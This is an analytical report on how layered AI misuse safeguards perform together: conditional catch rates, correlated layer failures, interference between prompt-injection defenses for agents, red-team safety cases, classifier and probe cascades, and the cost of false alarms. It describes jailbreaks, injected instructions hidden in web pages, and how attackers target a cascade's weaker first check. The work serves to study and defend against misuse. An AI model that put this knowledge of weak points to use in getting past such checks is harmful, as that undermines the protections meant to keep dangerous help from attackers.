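In the example, the fourth layer's 50% or 10% is a conditional catch rate, meaning the share of attempts it stops out of those that have already got past the other layers. Developers seldom publish this rate. They usually report how well a layer performs alone or how well the whole system performs.

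Testing a new layer alone doesn't show how many attempts it would stop that the other layers miss. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts get past the other layers. A new layer that stops 10 of those 20 and 490 of the other 980 has a solo catch rate of 50%. So does one that stops 2 of the 20 and 498 of the other 980, but it stops only a fifth as many of the attempts that the others miss. Correlations can be just as misleading. In the second case, the correlation between the new layer's failures and those of the other layers is only about 0.11, which most people would call weak. If it were about 0.14, with the same catch rates, the new layer would stop nothing that the others miss.

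In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) also express the gain from a second layer as the share of attacks that get past the first layer times the share of those that the second blocks. They point out that security researchers routinely recommend stacking safeguards because different ones should fail on different inputs, but that nobody had measured whether any pair does.

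Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, made a similar measurement for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. An agent can delete a database or publish a password in one step, so developers add checks between the agent's decision and its execution. Yang used 560 harmful actions to test a set of 174 fixed rules, which look for patterns in the text of an action, and several language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their failures had been unrelated, both would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. The second judge caught 89.5% of all the actions but only 30 of the 59 that the first judge had missed, a conditional catch rate of 51%.

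Improving a layer's solo score may therefore add no protection when layers are combined. Yang gave the rule layer extra rules for cloud services, which cut its solo misses by 20%, but they caught no additional action that any combination of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of the actions on its own, yet it stopped a few that the judges had missed. A buyer who compared only solo scores would have chosen the cloud rules over the list.

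A safeguard's miss rate can also depend on what counts as a catch. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human instead of approving or blocking them. It missed 1.4% of the actions if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. The right figure depends on whether anybody reviews the referrals, and the same applies to accounts that a monitoring system flags as suspicious.

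A company could estimate c directly by testing the proposed layer on attempts that got past its current safeguards, gathered from paid testers, bug bounties and real incidents. But good safeguards let few such attempts through. If the new layer stopped 10 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for c would run from 27% to 73%, and the layer in the worked example could be worth between $1.1 million and $2.9 million a year.

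Future bypasses may also differ from past ones. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the Amazon technique is a conditional catch rate, since the technique had already got past the other safeguards. But if that technique made up a tenth of what gets past the other layers, and the new classifier caught none of the rest, c would be about 10%.

### Why layers miss the same attempts

Two safeguards can fail together because they share a weakness or because some requests are harder for any safeguard to stop. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to separate these explanations by testing seven safeguards on two older open models. They first attacked a model repeatedly with no safeguards, and largely the same harmful requests succeeded each time. No pair of safeguards failed together measurably more than two of these unprotected runs did. With one classifier that blocked nearly everything excluded, adjusting for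 how hard each request was to stop removed 71% of the association between the safeguards' failures.

In Yang's data, difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' shared failures, depending on the measure. Nobody can yet say how much a company would gain by replacing one of two similar classifiers with a less similar one. If most of their shared failures come from difficult requests, the gain may be small.

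Multiplying the catch rates of individual safeguards overstates how well they work together. In every comparison precise enough to tell, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that more attacks got through the full stack than the separate measurements predicted. Most of their seven layers also did very little, so the number of layers is a poor measure of the system's protection. Against one kind of attack, one classifier cut the success rate from 74% to 3%, a second safeguard cut it from 74% to 65%, and the other five made no detectable difference. Against another kind, the best layer let 19% through.

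A new layer can be more valuable when the existing layers tend to miss the same attempts, provided it doesn't share their weakness. In the worked example, r is 2% only if the three layers fail independently. If they all tend to miss the same attempts, r could be as high as 10%, the share that the best of them misses. A fourth layer that catches half of the attempts that get past the other three would then be worth $10 million a year instead of $2 million. A fourth layer with the same weakness as the others would catch far fewer than half.

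Attackers can deliberately look for overlaps in what the safeguards miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work by McKenzie and colleagues in which attacks that targeted each layer in turn beat a pipeline that had resisted ordinary attacks.

Defenders of stacking reply that layers built in different ways fail in different ways, and Yang's results partly support them. Only 1.3% of the harmful actions got past both the fixed rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% predicted by multiplying their miss rates. The rules caught 52 (88%) of the 59 actions that judge missed, about the same as their overall catch rate. Yang also calculates how many independent layers each combination is equivalent to. When referrals to a human count as misses, rules plus one judge are equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1 layers, and two judges to only 1.2 to 1.4. Using judges from different companies made little difference, so a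 developer that adds a competitor's model as a second classifier shouldn't expect it to behave like an independent layer.

A layer built differently from the others can still perform poorly, however. The rules missed 53% of a set of actions in areas they were not written for. The safeguard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack that differed most from the others, a statistical check that used no AI model, blocked nothing. Yang also used a fixed list of actions, whereas an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without such an attacker, the data were too sparse to establish that the rules and the judges fail independently. Neither study tested account monitoring or identity checks, which differ from classifiers much more than one classifier differs from another.

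### When an extra layer makes things worse

The formula assumes that the other layers keep working as before. If a new layer weakens them, r rises and the benefit can become negative. Suppose the fourth layer in the worked example catches 10% of what reaches it, but account reviewers rely on it and become less careful, so monitoring catches 40% instead of 50%. The share of attempts getting through rises from 2% to 2.16%, which increases the company's expected loss by $320,000 a year, on top of what it pays for the new layer.

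Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, made the best-known version of this argument in 2004. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan warned that more guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce, in three ways. The first is common-mode error, where a single fault defeats several protections at once or an added part introduces a new fault. For example, an extra guard might be working for the thieves. The second is social shirking, where each guard does less because others are on duty. The third is overcompensation, where people who feel better protected take larger risks.

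All three have plausible counterparts in an AI company. Monitoring creates stores of sensitive conversations that an intruder or a dishonest employee could steal. A team that trains refusals may try less hard once it knows a classifier will screen the answers. A company that has added a layer may feel able to release a more dangerous model, which raises u for every attempt that still gets through.

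There is little evidence that these effects are large. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated a simple security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Such a simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not how often it operates in real organizations.

*Lessons for Layering* (2010), from ASIS, an association of security professionals, describes a real product that got a second anti-counterfeiting tag. The two tags confused retailers, who stopped checking either one. A trucking company that tracked important shipments by GPS found that its drivers had stopped watching their trucks, and one left a cab unlocked with the keys in the ignition. In July 2012, protesters cut through the fences of the Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee and got inside. People had believed its many layers of security were highly reliable, as Jones,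 Bandlow and colleagues note in *A Complex Systems Approach to More Resilient Multi-Layered Security Systems* (2016).

RAND reached the more balanced conclusion that layers of airport security can reinforce each other, achieving more than the sum of their separate effects, or interfere with each other and achieve less. For instance, screening can agitate ordinary passengers, which hides the nervousness that behavior detection officers look for. According to passages from the RAND report that appeared in Reason, an American magazine, body scanners might also make screeners less vigilant, and a layer with many false alarms can take staff and time away from other layers. False alarms could easily have the same effect at an AI company if the same people review a classifier's flags and suspicious accounts.

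The clearest evidence of interference between AI safeguards comes from a November 2026 test of defenses for agents. The attacks came from a third party, who hid instructions in a document or web page that the agent read while working for an honest user, rather than from the user. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) compared an undefended agent with agents protected by 65 different sets of one to four defenses, drawn from a pool of 13. The undefended agent completed 80% of ordinary tasks and carried out the attacker's goal in 13.3% of attacks. One set of four defenses reduced successful attacks to zero, but the agent then completed only 5% of ordinary tasks (2 of 40). A set of two defenses let 0.4% of attacks succeed, and the agent completed 77.5% of the tasks.

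The researchers traced 30 of the four-defense stack's 38 failures to interactions between defenses, and found similar conflicts in other combinations. One defense reminded the agent of the user's task each time a tool returned a result, but a second defense deleted the reminder as suspicious text. Another defense marked text from outside sources so that the agent would treat it with caution, but it also marked a file's ID number, and the agent then couldn't find the file.

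The stack's perfect security score was partly a result of this damage, since an agent that fails at almost every task will usually fail at the attacker's too. When the researchers designed attacks for each stack, the success rate was 8% against the four defenses and also 8% against the two. A safeguard can achieve a high catch rate by breaking the product, so the rate means little unless the same test also measures how well the agent does ordinary work.

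Chen and colleagues also found layers that reinforced each other. Their two-defense stack puts markers around outside text and limits which tools the agent may use. Under attack, the agent completed 75% of its tasks with both defenses, compared with 48% and 53% with either one alone. Pairs of text filters let an average of 7.1% of attacks succeed, compared with 1.7% when a text filter was paired with a control on the agent's actions.

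Engineers can repair some of the interference if they notice it. One change to how the defenses passed information along raised the share of ordinary tasks the four-defense stack completed from 5% to 35%, and still no attacks succeeded on the original test. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) stacked four defenses for an agent's memory, and one of them lost access to the stored memories and failed on every question. Because the program crashed, Bhowmik found and fixed the error before the main tests, but an error that caused no crash could have been mistaken for a valid result. The repaired stack showed no interference on ordinary conversations, and its computing needs were the sum of those of the four defenses.

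A company also can't rely on a single test to measure how much risk a safeguard removes. In *NRT-Bench* (2026), which simulates AI operators in safety-critical control rooms, the same set of guardrails made attacks less successful with one underlying model and more successful with another. Safeguards that passed earlier tests may therefore need testing again whenever the company replaces the model.

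### From testers' hours to yearly risk

Another weakness of catch rates is that attackers can try again. If a layer stops half of all tries and each try is independent, someone who tries ten times has only about a one in a thousand chance of being stopped every time. The formula's r and c therefore have to describe everything one attacker does, not a single request. Over repeated tries, a safeguard often works by making the attacker spend more time, so its value depends on how many people give up.

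*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) builds a method on this idea. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. The paper presents one for a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

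Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what someone trying to misuse the model would need to ask. A red team, a group of people paid to defeat the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1 by how close it comes to what the model would say without safeguards. Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent, and the developer combines the curves to estimate how long it takes to get any given number of answers.

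Account bans would constantly interrupt this work, so the developer tests them separately. In the main test, the testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have lost one and adds a time penalty. A second team determines the size of the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

The next step turns time into risk. Suppose that someone with an unguarded model could make Q useful requests a day, and that getting n answers past the safeguards takes an extra E(n) days. Work that would have taken n/Q days now takes n/Q + E(n), but leads to the same chance of success. The developer combines this slower progress with an estimate of how long attackers are willing to persist:

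yearly risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average covers attackers who give up at different times. The model's uplift is this average minus the risk that would exist if the model had never been released.

Safeguards can prevent misuse without permanently blocking anyone, because some attackers give up when the work takes longer. In an invented example, a novice using an unguarded model needs 60 days of work and 180 answers for a 10% chance of success. Getting those answers past the safeguards takes 90 more days, so the same chance now requires 150 days. If 40% of attackers would persist for 60 days but only 10% for 150, the safeguards reduce the number who get that far by three-quarters.

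Clymer and colleagues evaluate the whole set of safeguards, but a developer could measure how much risk one layer removes by estimating the yearly risk with and without it. This would be better than multiplying the rates at which each layer catches misuse on its own, because testers would attack the working system, where layers can overlap or interfere with each other. It would also cost much more, since a fair comparison needs two groups of testers, or one group that hasn't yet learned how to beat the system. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses a related measure, the expected amount in dollars that an attacker must spend to defeat a model's safeguards. This makes models easier to compare but doesn't estimate the harm that follows.

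The safety case depends on many assumptions. The harmful requests must be representative, and the testers must be more skilled than the novices they stand in for, have at least equal resources, and have good reason to try hard. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying testers large sums for success and choosing testers who own no shares in the developer, because a shareholder might prefer the model to pass.

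The risk calculation adds six assumptions of its own, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are false:

- Nobody succeeds with less than two weeks' work.
- The number of attempts a year is fixed and they are spread evenly over time.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The model affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.
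- They need only a fixed number of answers a day and gain nothing from more.

The paper proposes choosing inputs that overstate the risk, which is harder for some assumptions than for others. Attempts are not independent if one person finds a universal jailbreak and publishes it, because E(n) then falls for everyone. A capable model might also attract people who would never have tried without it, which would increase the number of attempts as well as speed them up.

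In a separate simulation, Clymer and colleagues model a published jailbreak by letting the safeguards fail completely on a chosen day. With their example inputs, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, because attackers still need time to finish their work. A developer that always repairs its safeguards or restricts access within one month would therefore stay below the limit. To notice a jailbreak in time, the developer would have to keep a red team working for as long as the model is on sale.

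This protection depends on the harm taking time, as when a novice needs months to build a weapon. It doesn't suit exploit code for a known software flaw, which an attacker might get in one answer and use the same day. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open problem. Cyberattacks also take so many forms that a representative set of requests would be hard to write.

The method can't be more reliable than its red team. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that testers who find no flaw haven't shown that the risk is low, especially if they had little time or access, and that results vary with who the testers are and what instructions they get. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They still think a toy model is better than none, but warn that a developer that makes every input pessimistic may raise false alarms and burden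 itself unnecessarily.

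## What refusals and classifiers stop, and what they cost to run

Developers usually train refusals through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. If the raters prefer a polite refusal to instructions for making a nerve agent, the model learns to refuse such requests. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they write attacks on the model and train it to resist them. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company also trains its reasoning models on its safety policies, so that they can check a request against a policy before replying.

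Nearly all of the cost of refusals comes before the model's release. After release, the model has to read each request anyway, and a refusal is usually shorter than the answer it replaces. A reasoning model may write some extra text about the policy, but the company doesn't have to run a second system. On computing costs alone, refusals are cheap enough to be worth having even if they stop few attacks.

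Refusal training stops few skilled attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of jailbreak attempts aimed at chemical weapons, and its trained refusals stopped 14%. The researchers had kept only attempts that succeeded on a model without safety training, so the 14% applies to competent attacks. Refusals probably stop a much higher share of direct requests for dangerous help.

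Attackers can get past refusals because the model learns from limited examples and has to generalize to anything a user might write. Bengio and colleagues note that developers struggle to specify the behavior they want precisely enough for a model to show it reliably in so many situations. The model is also trained to be helpful and follow instructions, and an attacker can try to make that training override its refusals. A phrasing that gets past refusals usually keeps working until the developer retrains the model.

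More capable models aren't automatically harder to jailbreak. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the UK government's AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science exam with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

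### How developers build a classifier

Anthropic trains its classifiers using what it calls a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifier should allow and block. The version for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes examples of both allowed and blocked questions and answers. Other software translates and paraphrases these examples and adds known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognize disguised content. Anthropic mixes in ordinary harmless text and trains a Claude model on the result. When a new threat appears, the company can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without changing the main model.

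Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are hard to classify. The constitution for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a pair of freely downloadable classifiers from Astroware AI, has 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmless prompts with the same topic and similar vocabulary but a different intent, so that the classifier couldn't rely on alarming words. On seven public benchmarks, the smaller version still blocked an average of 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Such benchmarks include many borderline prompts, so it would probably block a smaller share of ordinary traffic.

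A trained classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which it blocks. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more honest users. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives below fixed limits. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, instead gave each kind of error a weight. One percentage point of blocked ordinary requests counted as much as ten points of missed attacks or 25 points of blocked harmless questions about cybersecurity. Any company that sets a threshold implicitly chooses a rough weight for false alarms relative to missed attacks.

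The developer chooses what the classifier checks. An input classifier can block a request before the model starts answering, while an output classifier has to score the answer as the model writes it and can't take back words that have already reached the user. An exchange classifier scores the answer together with the request, because an answer that looks harmless alone may be clearly harmful as a reply to that request.

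### The classifiers of January 2025

Anthropic's first published test used a prototype that put security ahead of usability. The company invited 405 people to attack it through a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The testers spent an estimated 4,700 hours and submitted 113 reports, but no report had answers to all ten questions. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product.

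Anthropic traced one report's apparent success to a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. So in practice, a classifier's catch rate also depends on the software around it.

Sharma and colleagues then ran a sample of the testers' prompts against different combinations of layers. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against a model with no safety training, 14% against one trained to refuse, 2% once they added an input classifier and 0.5% with an output classifier as well. Refusals therefore stopped about one in eight of the prompts that would otherwise have succeeded. The input classifier stopped about 86% of those that got past the refusals, and the output classifier stopped 75% of the rest. To decide whether to add a layer, a developer needs to know this share, how much the new layer stops of what the earlier ones miss. The results suggest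 that the output classifier did more than repeat the input classifier.

The sample is unusual, though, because the testers wrote these prompts to get past classifiers and often changed a question so much that even the unprotected model gave nothing useful. That probably explains why only 16% succeeded with no safeguards.

For everyday use, the researchers built a cheaper version from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, covering only chemical weapons, and gave it many more examples of harmless content. Refusals alone had stopped 14% of jailbreak attempts. With these classifiers added, the system stopped 95% of the same attempts. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals. It also depends on how many subjects the classifiers cover. The same method,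 used with the prototype's broader constitution, produced a false positive rate of about 1.74%.

The testers had not attacked this improved version directly. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

### What each change bought in 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) compared four systems, each of which changed part of the one before. Testers again tried to get answers about weapons, this time to eight questions. The researchers counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got useful answers to more than five of them.

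| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Computing cost (oldest system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

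Checking the whole exchange roughly halved both the vulnerability rate and refusals. It raised computing costs by 50%, because a larger model now checked the answers. Testers had found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions from the old system, and they reported that these took an average of 27 hours of work. They found one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

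The next system was a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checked every exchange and passed only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The cheap classifier cost about a third as much to run as the accurate one and passed on about 10% of traffic. Computing costs fell by a factor of 5.4, with almost no change in the vulnerability rate. An updated version of the accurate classifier cut costs threefold by itself, and the cascade accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.8. The system may have been somewhat easier to break than the exchange classifier. High-risk vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours to find, and experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks with automated tools and considerable effort.

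The last system replaced the lightweight classifier with a probe. As a language model processes each token, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies the activations by weights learned from labeled examples and adds the results to get a harm score. Averaging the score over recent tokens keeps a single odd word from triggering the probe. The probe needs very little computation because the main model has already produced the activations. For one of Google's open models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

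The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the accurate classifier, and the system combined their scores to make the final decision. Computing costs fell by another factor of eight.

A probe can also catch attacks that a separate classifier misses. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier tests, a probe combined with a small classifier missed fewer attacks than two separate classifiers together. The probe's scores also correlated less with the small classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. This fits Yang's finding that layers built in different ways overlap less. But on its own, the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did, which may be why the refusal rate rose from 0.036% to 0.050% in the last step.

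Anthropic says the final system cuts refusals by 87% for about 1% extra computing. The 87% is the drop from the 0.38% refusal rate reported in 2025 to the new rate of 0.05%. The drop is only about 30% from the old design's rate in the newer study, which was 0.073%. The 1% applies to traffic on Claude Opus 4, a large and expensive model, and the same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper one.

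The savings in computing are much more certain than the gains in security, which rest on very few vulnerabilities. If the oldest and newest systems were equally hard to break, a result at least this favorable to the newest would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. This is fair evidence that the newer systems are better as a group, but it doesn't show which of them is most secure. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed some of the questions and rewards between tests.

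### How a cascade changes the economics

The average computing cost of checking an exchange in a cascade is

cost = cost of the first check + f × cost of the second check

where f is the share of traffic that the first check passes on. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, use this formula with illustrative costs. They put a probe at 0.1% of the main model's computing and a large separate classifier at 25%. If the probe passes on 5% of traffic, the cascade costs 0.1% + 5% × 25%, or about 1.4%, instead of 25%. Even a second check as expensive as the main model would bring the total to only 5.1%. A company can therefore afford a much more careful second check than it could run on everything.

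The same formula explains the eightfold saving in the 2026 study. If running the accurate classifier on one exchange takes one unit of compute, the cascade with a lighter first classifier used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange. Replacing that first classifier with a probe that takes almost no compute and passes 5.5% of exchanges to the accurate classifier reduces the total to about 0.055 units, an eighth as much.

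A cascade also makes the first check's false alarms less harmful. When the first check flags an honest request, the developer pays for a second check, and the user usually notices nothing. The developer can therefore set the first check's threshold low enough to flag nearly every attack.

Savings this large can make a layer worth its cost when it wasn't before. In the earlier worked example, adding classifiers to a model that already had refusals and account monitoring was worth $36 million a year. If the company spends $1 billion a year running its models, the classifiers would cost $237 million at the 2025 overhead of 23.7%. Their benefit-to-cost ratio would be 0.15, which fails even the generous British rule. At an overhead of 1%, they would cost $10 million and have a ratio of 3.6, which passes the strict rule even if they stop no more attacks than before. These figures leave out the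 cost of false alarms.

The cascade saves money only if few requests look suspicious. In cybersecurity, ordinary programming can look like preparation for an attack, so the first check may send more requests for further checking, which makes the cascade cost more to run.

A cascade can't catch an attack that its first check clears. If that first check, a probe, misses 5% of attacks, at least 5% get through, however good the second check is. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that attackers could concentrate on the weaker first check.

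### Results from other developers

Google DeepMind found similar savings when it tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. A cascade that used a language model for less than 10% of requests made fewer errors than the language model alone, and the best such cascade cost about one-fiftieth as much. The error bars were wide, but Google went on to use probes in its public Gemini products.

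The cascade remained vulnerable to determined attackers. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 9% of short, plainly worded harmful requests, 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of requests that another model had rewritten to hide their purpose. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21% of the rewritten requests. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defense.

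OpenAI also uses a cascade. In areas such as biology, small classifiers pick out the relevant content, and a reasoning model then checks it against a written policy. OpenAI can change the policy without retraining anything, but the reasoning takes a lot of computing. In October 2025, the company said that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of all computing in some recent launches, or up to about 19% on top of the computing used for everything else. OpenAI often starts a new product with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjusts them as it learns more about the risks, so 16% is probably closer to a peak than to the normal share.

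The company Reflection AI published the newest results in November 2026. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on more than a million labeled segments of conversations in which the company's Beam model and other models worked as agents. They set the probe to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions. At that setting, it caught 93.1% of harmful segments in new sessions, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that judged each segment once. The probe flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions.

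The paper's figures suggest that "almost free" is an exaggeration. Running the probe on its own processor reduced Beam's output by only 0.6%, but this added a fifth processor to the four Beam was already using, a 25% increase in hardware. When the probe shared one of the four, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The 4.8% is a better guide to the cost, unless a company can use one extra processor to check many copies of the model.

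Alfano and colleagues also applied the probe to recorded attacks by an automated red-teaming agent. Without the probe, 8.27% of the attempts had succeeded. The probe flagged 93% of those successes, leaving 0.56% of all attempts both successful and undetected. The result is less impressive when counted by goal, which matters more for an attacker who can keep trying. The agent had achieved 77 of 88 harmful goals, and for 16 of those the probe missed at least one successful attempt. The agent also got no feedback from the probe, so it had no chance to learn how to avoid detection.

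### Expert hours and real attackers

AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. The experts needed 10 minutes for one model, because a publicly known technique worked, and more than seven hours for the other, because they had to develop a new technique. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, usually more easily for requests outside biology.

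Seven hours is much longer than ten minutes, but it would hardly deter a well-funded group with its own experts. AISI expects a novice to need far longer, so the added protection is mainly against people with little skill. Even that protection could shrink if attackers automate the work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours a human expert needs may overstate how long a safeguard would hold against someone with such software.

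Someone who gets past a safeguard may still not get useful help. AISI cautions that its tests don't check whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. Anthropic's 2025 tests had a similar weakness, because many of the best-scoring reports got their points from long, rambling answers that would have been much less useful than an unprotected model's.

A jailbreak can also make the model worse at its work. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32% and 49% under two attacks that disguised requests and answers. In the earlier formula, these attacks lowered u, the harm that a successful attempt adds. A catch rate doesn't measure this benefit of making attackers disguise their requests. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers can probably find methods that damage the model's abilities less.

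None of these studies measures how well safeguards work against people who intend harm. The tests could make safeguards look weaker or stronger than they are. Anthropic's 2025 testers knew how the system was built and learned which of their answers had passed, advantages that a real novice wouldn't have. But they worked on fixed questions for limited rewards, while a real attacker can choose the questions, work for months and share discoveries.

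Data from real use can't easily show how much misuse classifiers stop. A company can count the requests that its classifiers block, but it usually doesn't know which came from malicious users. It also can't count the attacks that its classifiers miss, because those attacks look like ordinary conversations in the records. To find them, it needs evidence from outside the classifier, such as an account's later activity, a police investigation or a cyberattack traced back to the model.

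## What false alarms cost legitimate users

Suppose ten of a model's 10 million sessions are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would block about ten malicious sessions and 10,000 harmless ones. Because malicious sessions are so rare, only about one in 1,000 blocked sessions would be malicious, even though the classifier is very accurate.

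If a share p of sessions is malicious, and the classifier catches a share c of those and flags a share f of the rest, the share of blocks that stop a real attacker is

p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Over 100 million sessions in this example, raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% would stop one more attacker, while halving the false positive rate would spare 50,000 honest users from being blocked. The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half of the blocks to be correct.

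A company can tolerate more mistakes from a safeguard that doesn't block anybody. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a system in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation just after answering. At a false positive rate of 1%, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of those with high priority. That rate would produce 100,000 mistaken flags in 10 million harmless sessions, but a priority score helps reviewers decide which flags to read first. The users would already have their answers, so the mistakes would do much less damage than blocking the same sessions.

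False alarms also add up over a session. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of requests and its errors are independent, a session of 50 requests has a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm, and a session of 500 requests has a 39% chance. The errors probably cluster, because a project that looks suspicious once tends to look suspicious again. In that case fewer sessions have a false alarm, but some have many. Either way, long tasks are the most likely to trigger a false alarm, and according to Anthropic, those are the tasks where Fable 5 most outperforms the company's other models.

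### Putting a price on a false alarm

A user whose request falls back to a weaker model may lose only the minute or two it takes to read the notice and check the answer. If the weaker model makes a mistake, fixing it may take another 15 minutes. A block in the middle of a long task can waste hours of work. Suppose that out of 100 false alarms, 70 waste two minutes each, 25 waste 15 minutes and five waste two hours. The average loss is about 11 minutes, or $19 for somebody whose time is worth $100 an hour. In this invented example, the five longest delays account for more than half of the lost time, so preventing interruptions to long tasks could help users more than preventing a larger number of other false alarms.

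False alarms that slow down people defending computer systems may do far more harm than wasting the defenders' time. *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Gidi Cohen, chief executive of Bonfy.AI, on how little time defenders have. A serious flaw found by the model takes about two weeks to patch on average, while Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, built working exploits for a published flaw in under a day. If one in every 1,000 blocked defenders failed to prevent a $1 million break-in because of the block, the average cost of blocking a defender would be $1,000, over 50 times the value of the lost time. The real proportion could be much lower, because a blocked defender can still use the fallback model or other tools.

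Whether $19 is too much depends on how much harm the blocks prevent. In the earlier worked example, refusals and account monitoring alone would stop 80% of serious attempts, and each attempt that got through caused an expected loss of $10 million. With ten malicious sessions, adding the classifier would stop about two more attackers and prevent about $20 million of harm. Dividing that $20 million by the number of false alarms gives the highest cost per false alarm at which the classifier is still worthwhile, ignoring computing costs.

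| False positive rate | False alarms | Break-even cost if no blocked attacker finds equal help elsewhere | Break-even cost if 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | $2,000 | $200 |
| 5% | 500,000 | $40 | $4 |

At $19 per false alarm, the classifier is worth having in three of the four cases. The exception is when the classifier is crude and most attackers could get help elsewhere. So blocking 1,000 honest users for every attacker isn't enough by itself to show that a classifier is a bad idea.

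### Fable 5's launch

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). They triggered in less than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks as well as mistakes, so it is an upper limit on the error rate. The figure is also per session, while the January 2026 study of Anthropic's newer classifiers found a refusal rate of 0.05% per request. At that rate, if errors are independent, about 2.5% of 50-request sessions would contain a refusal, so the two figures may be closer than they look.

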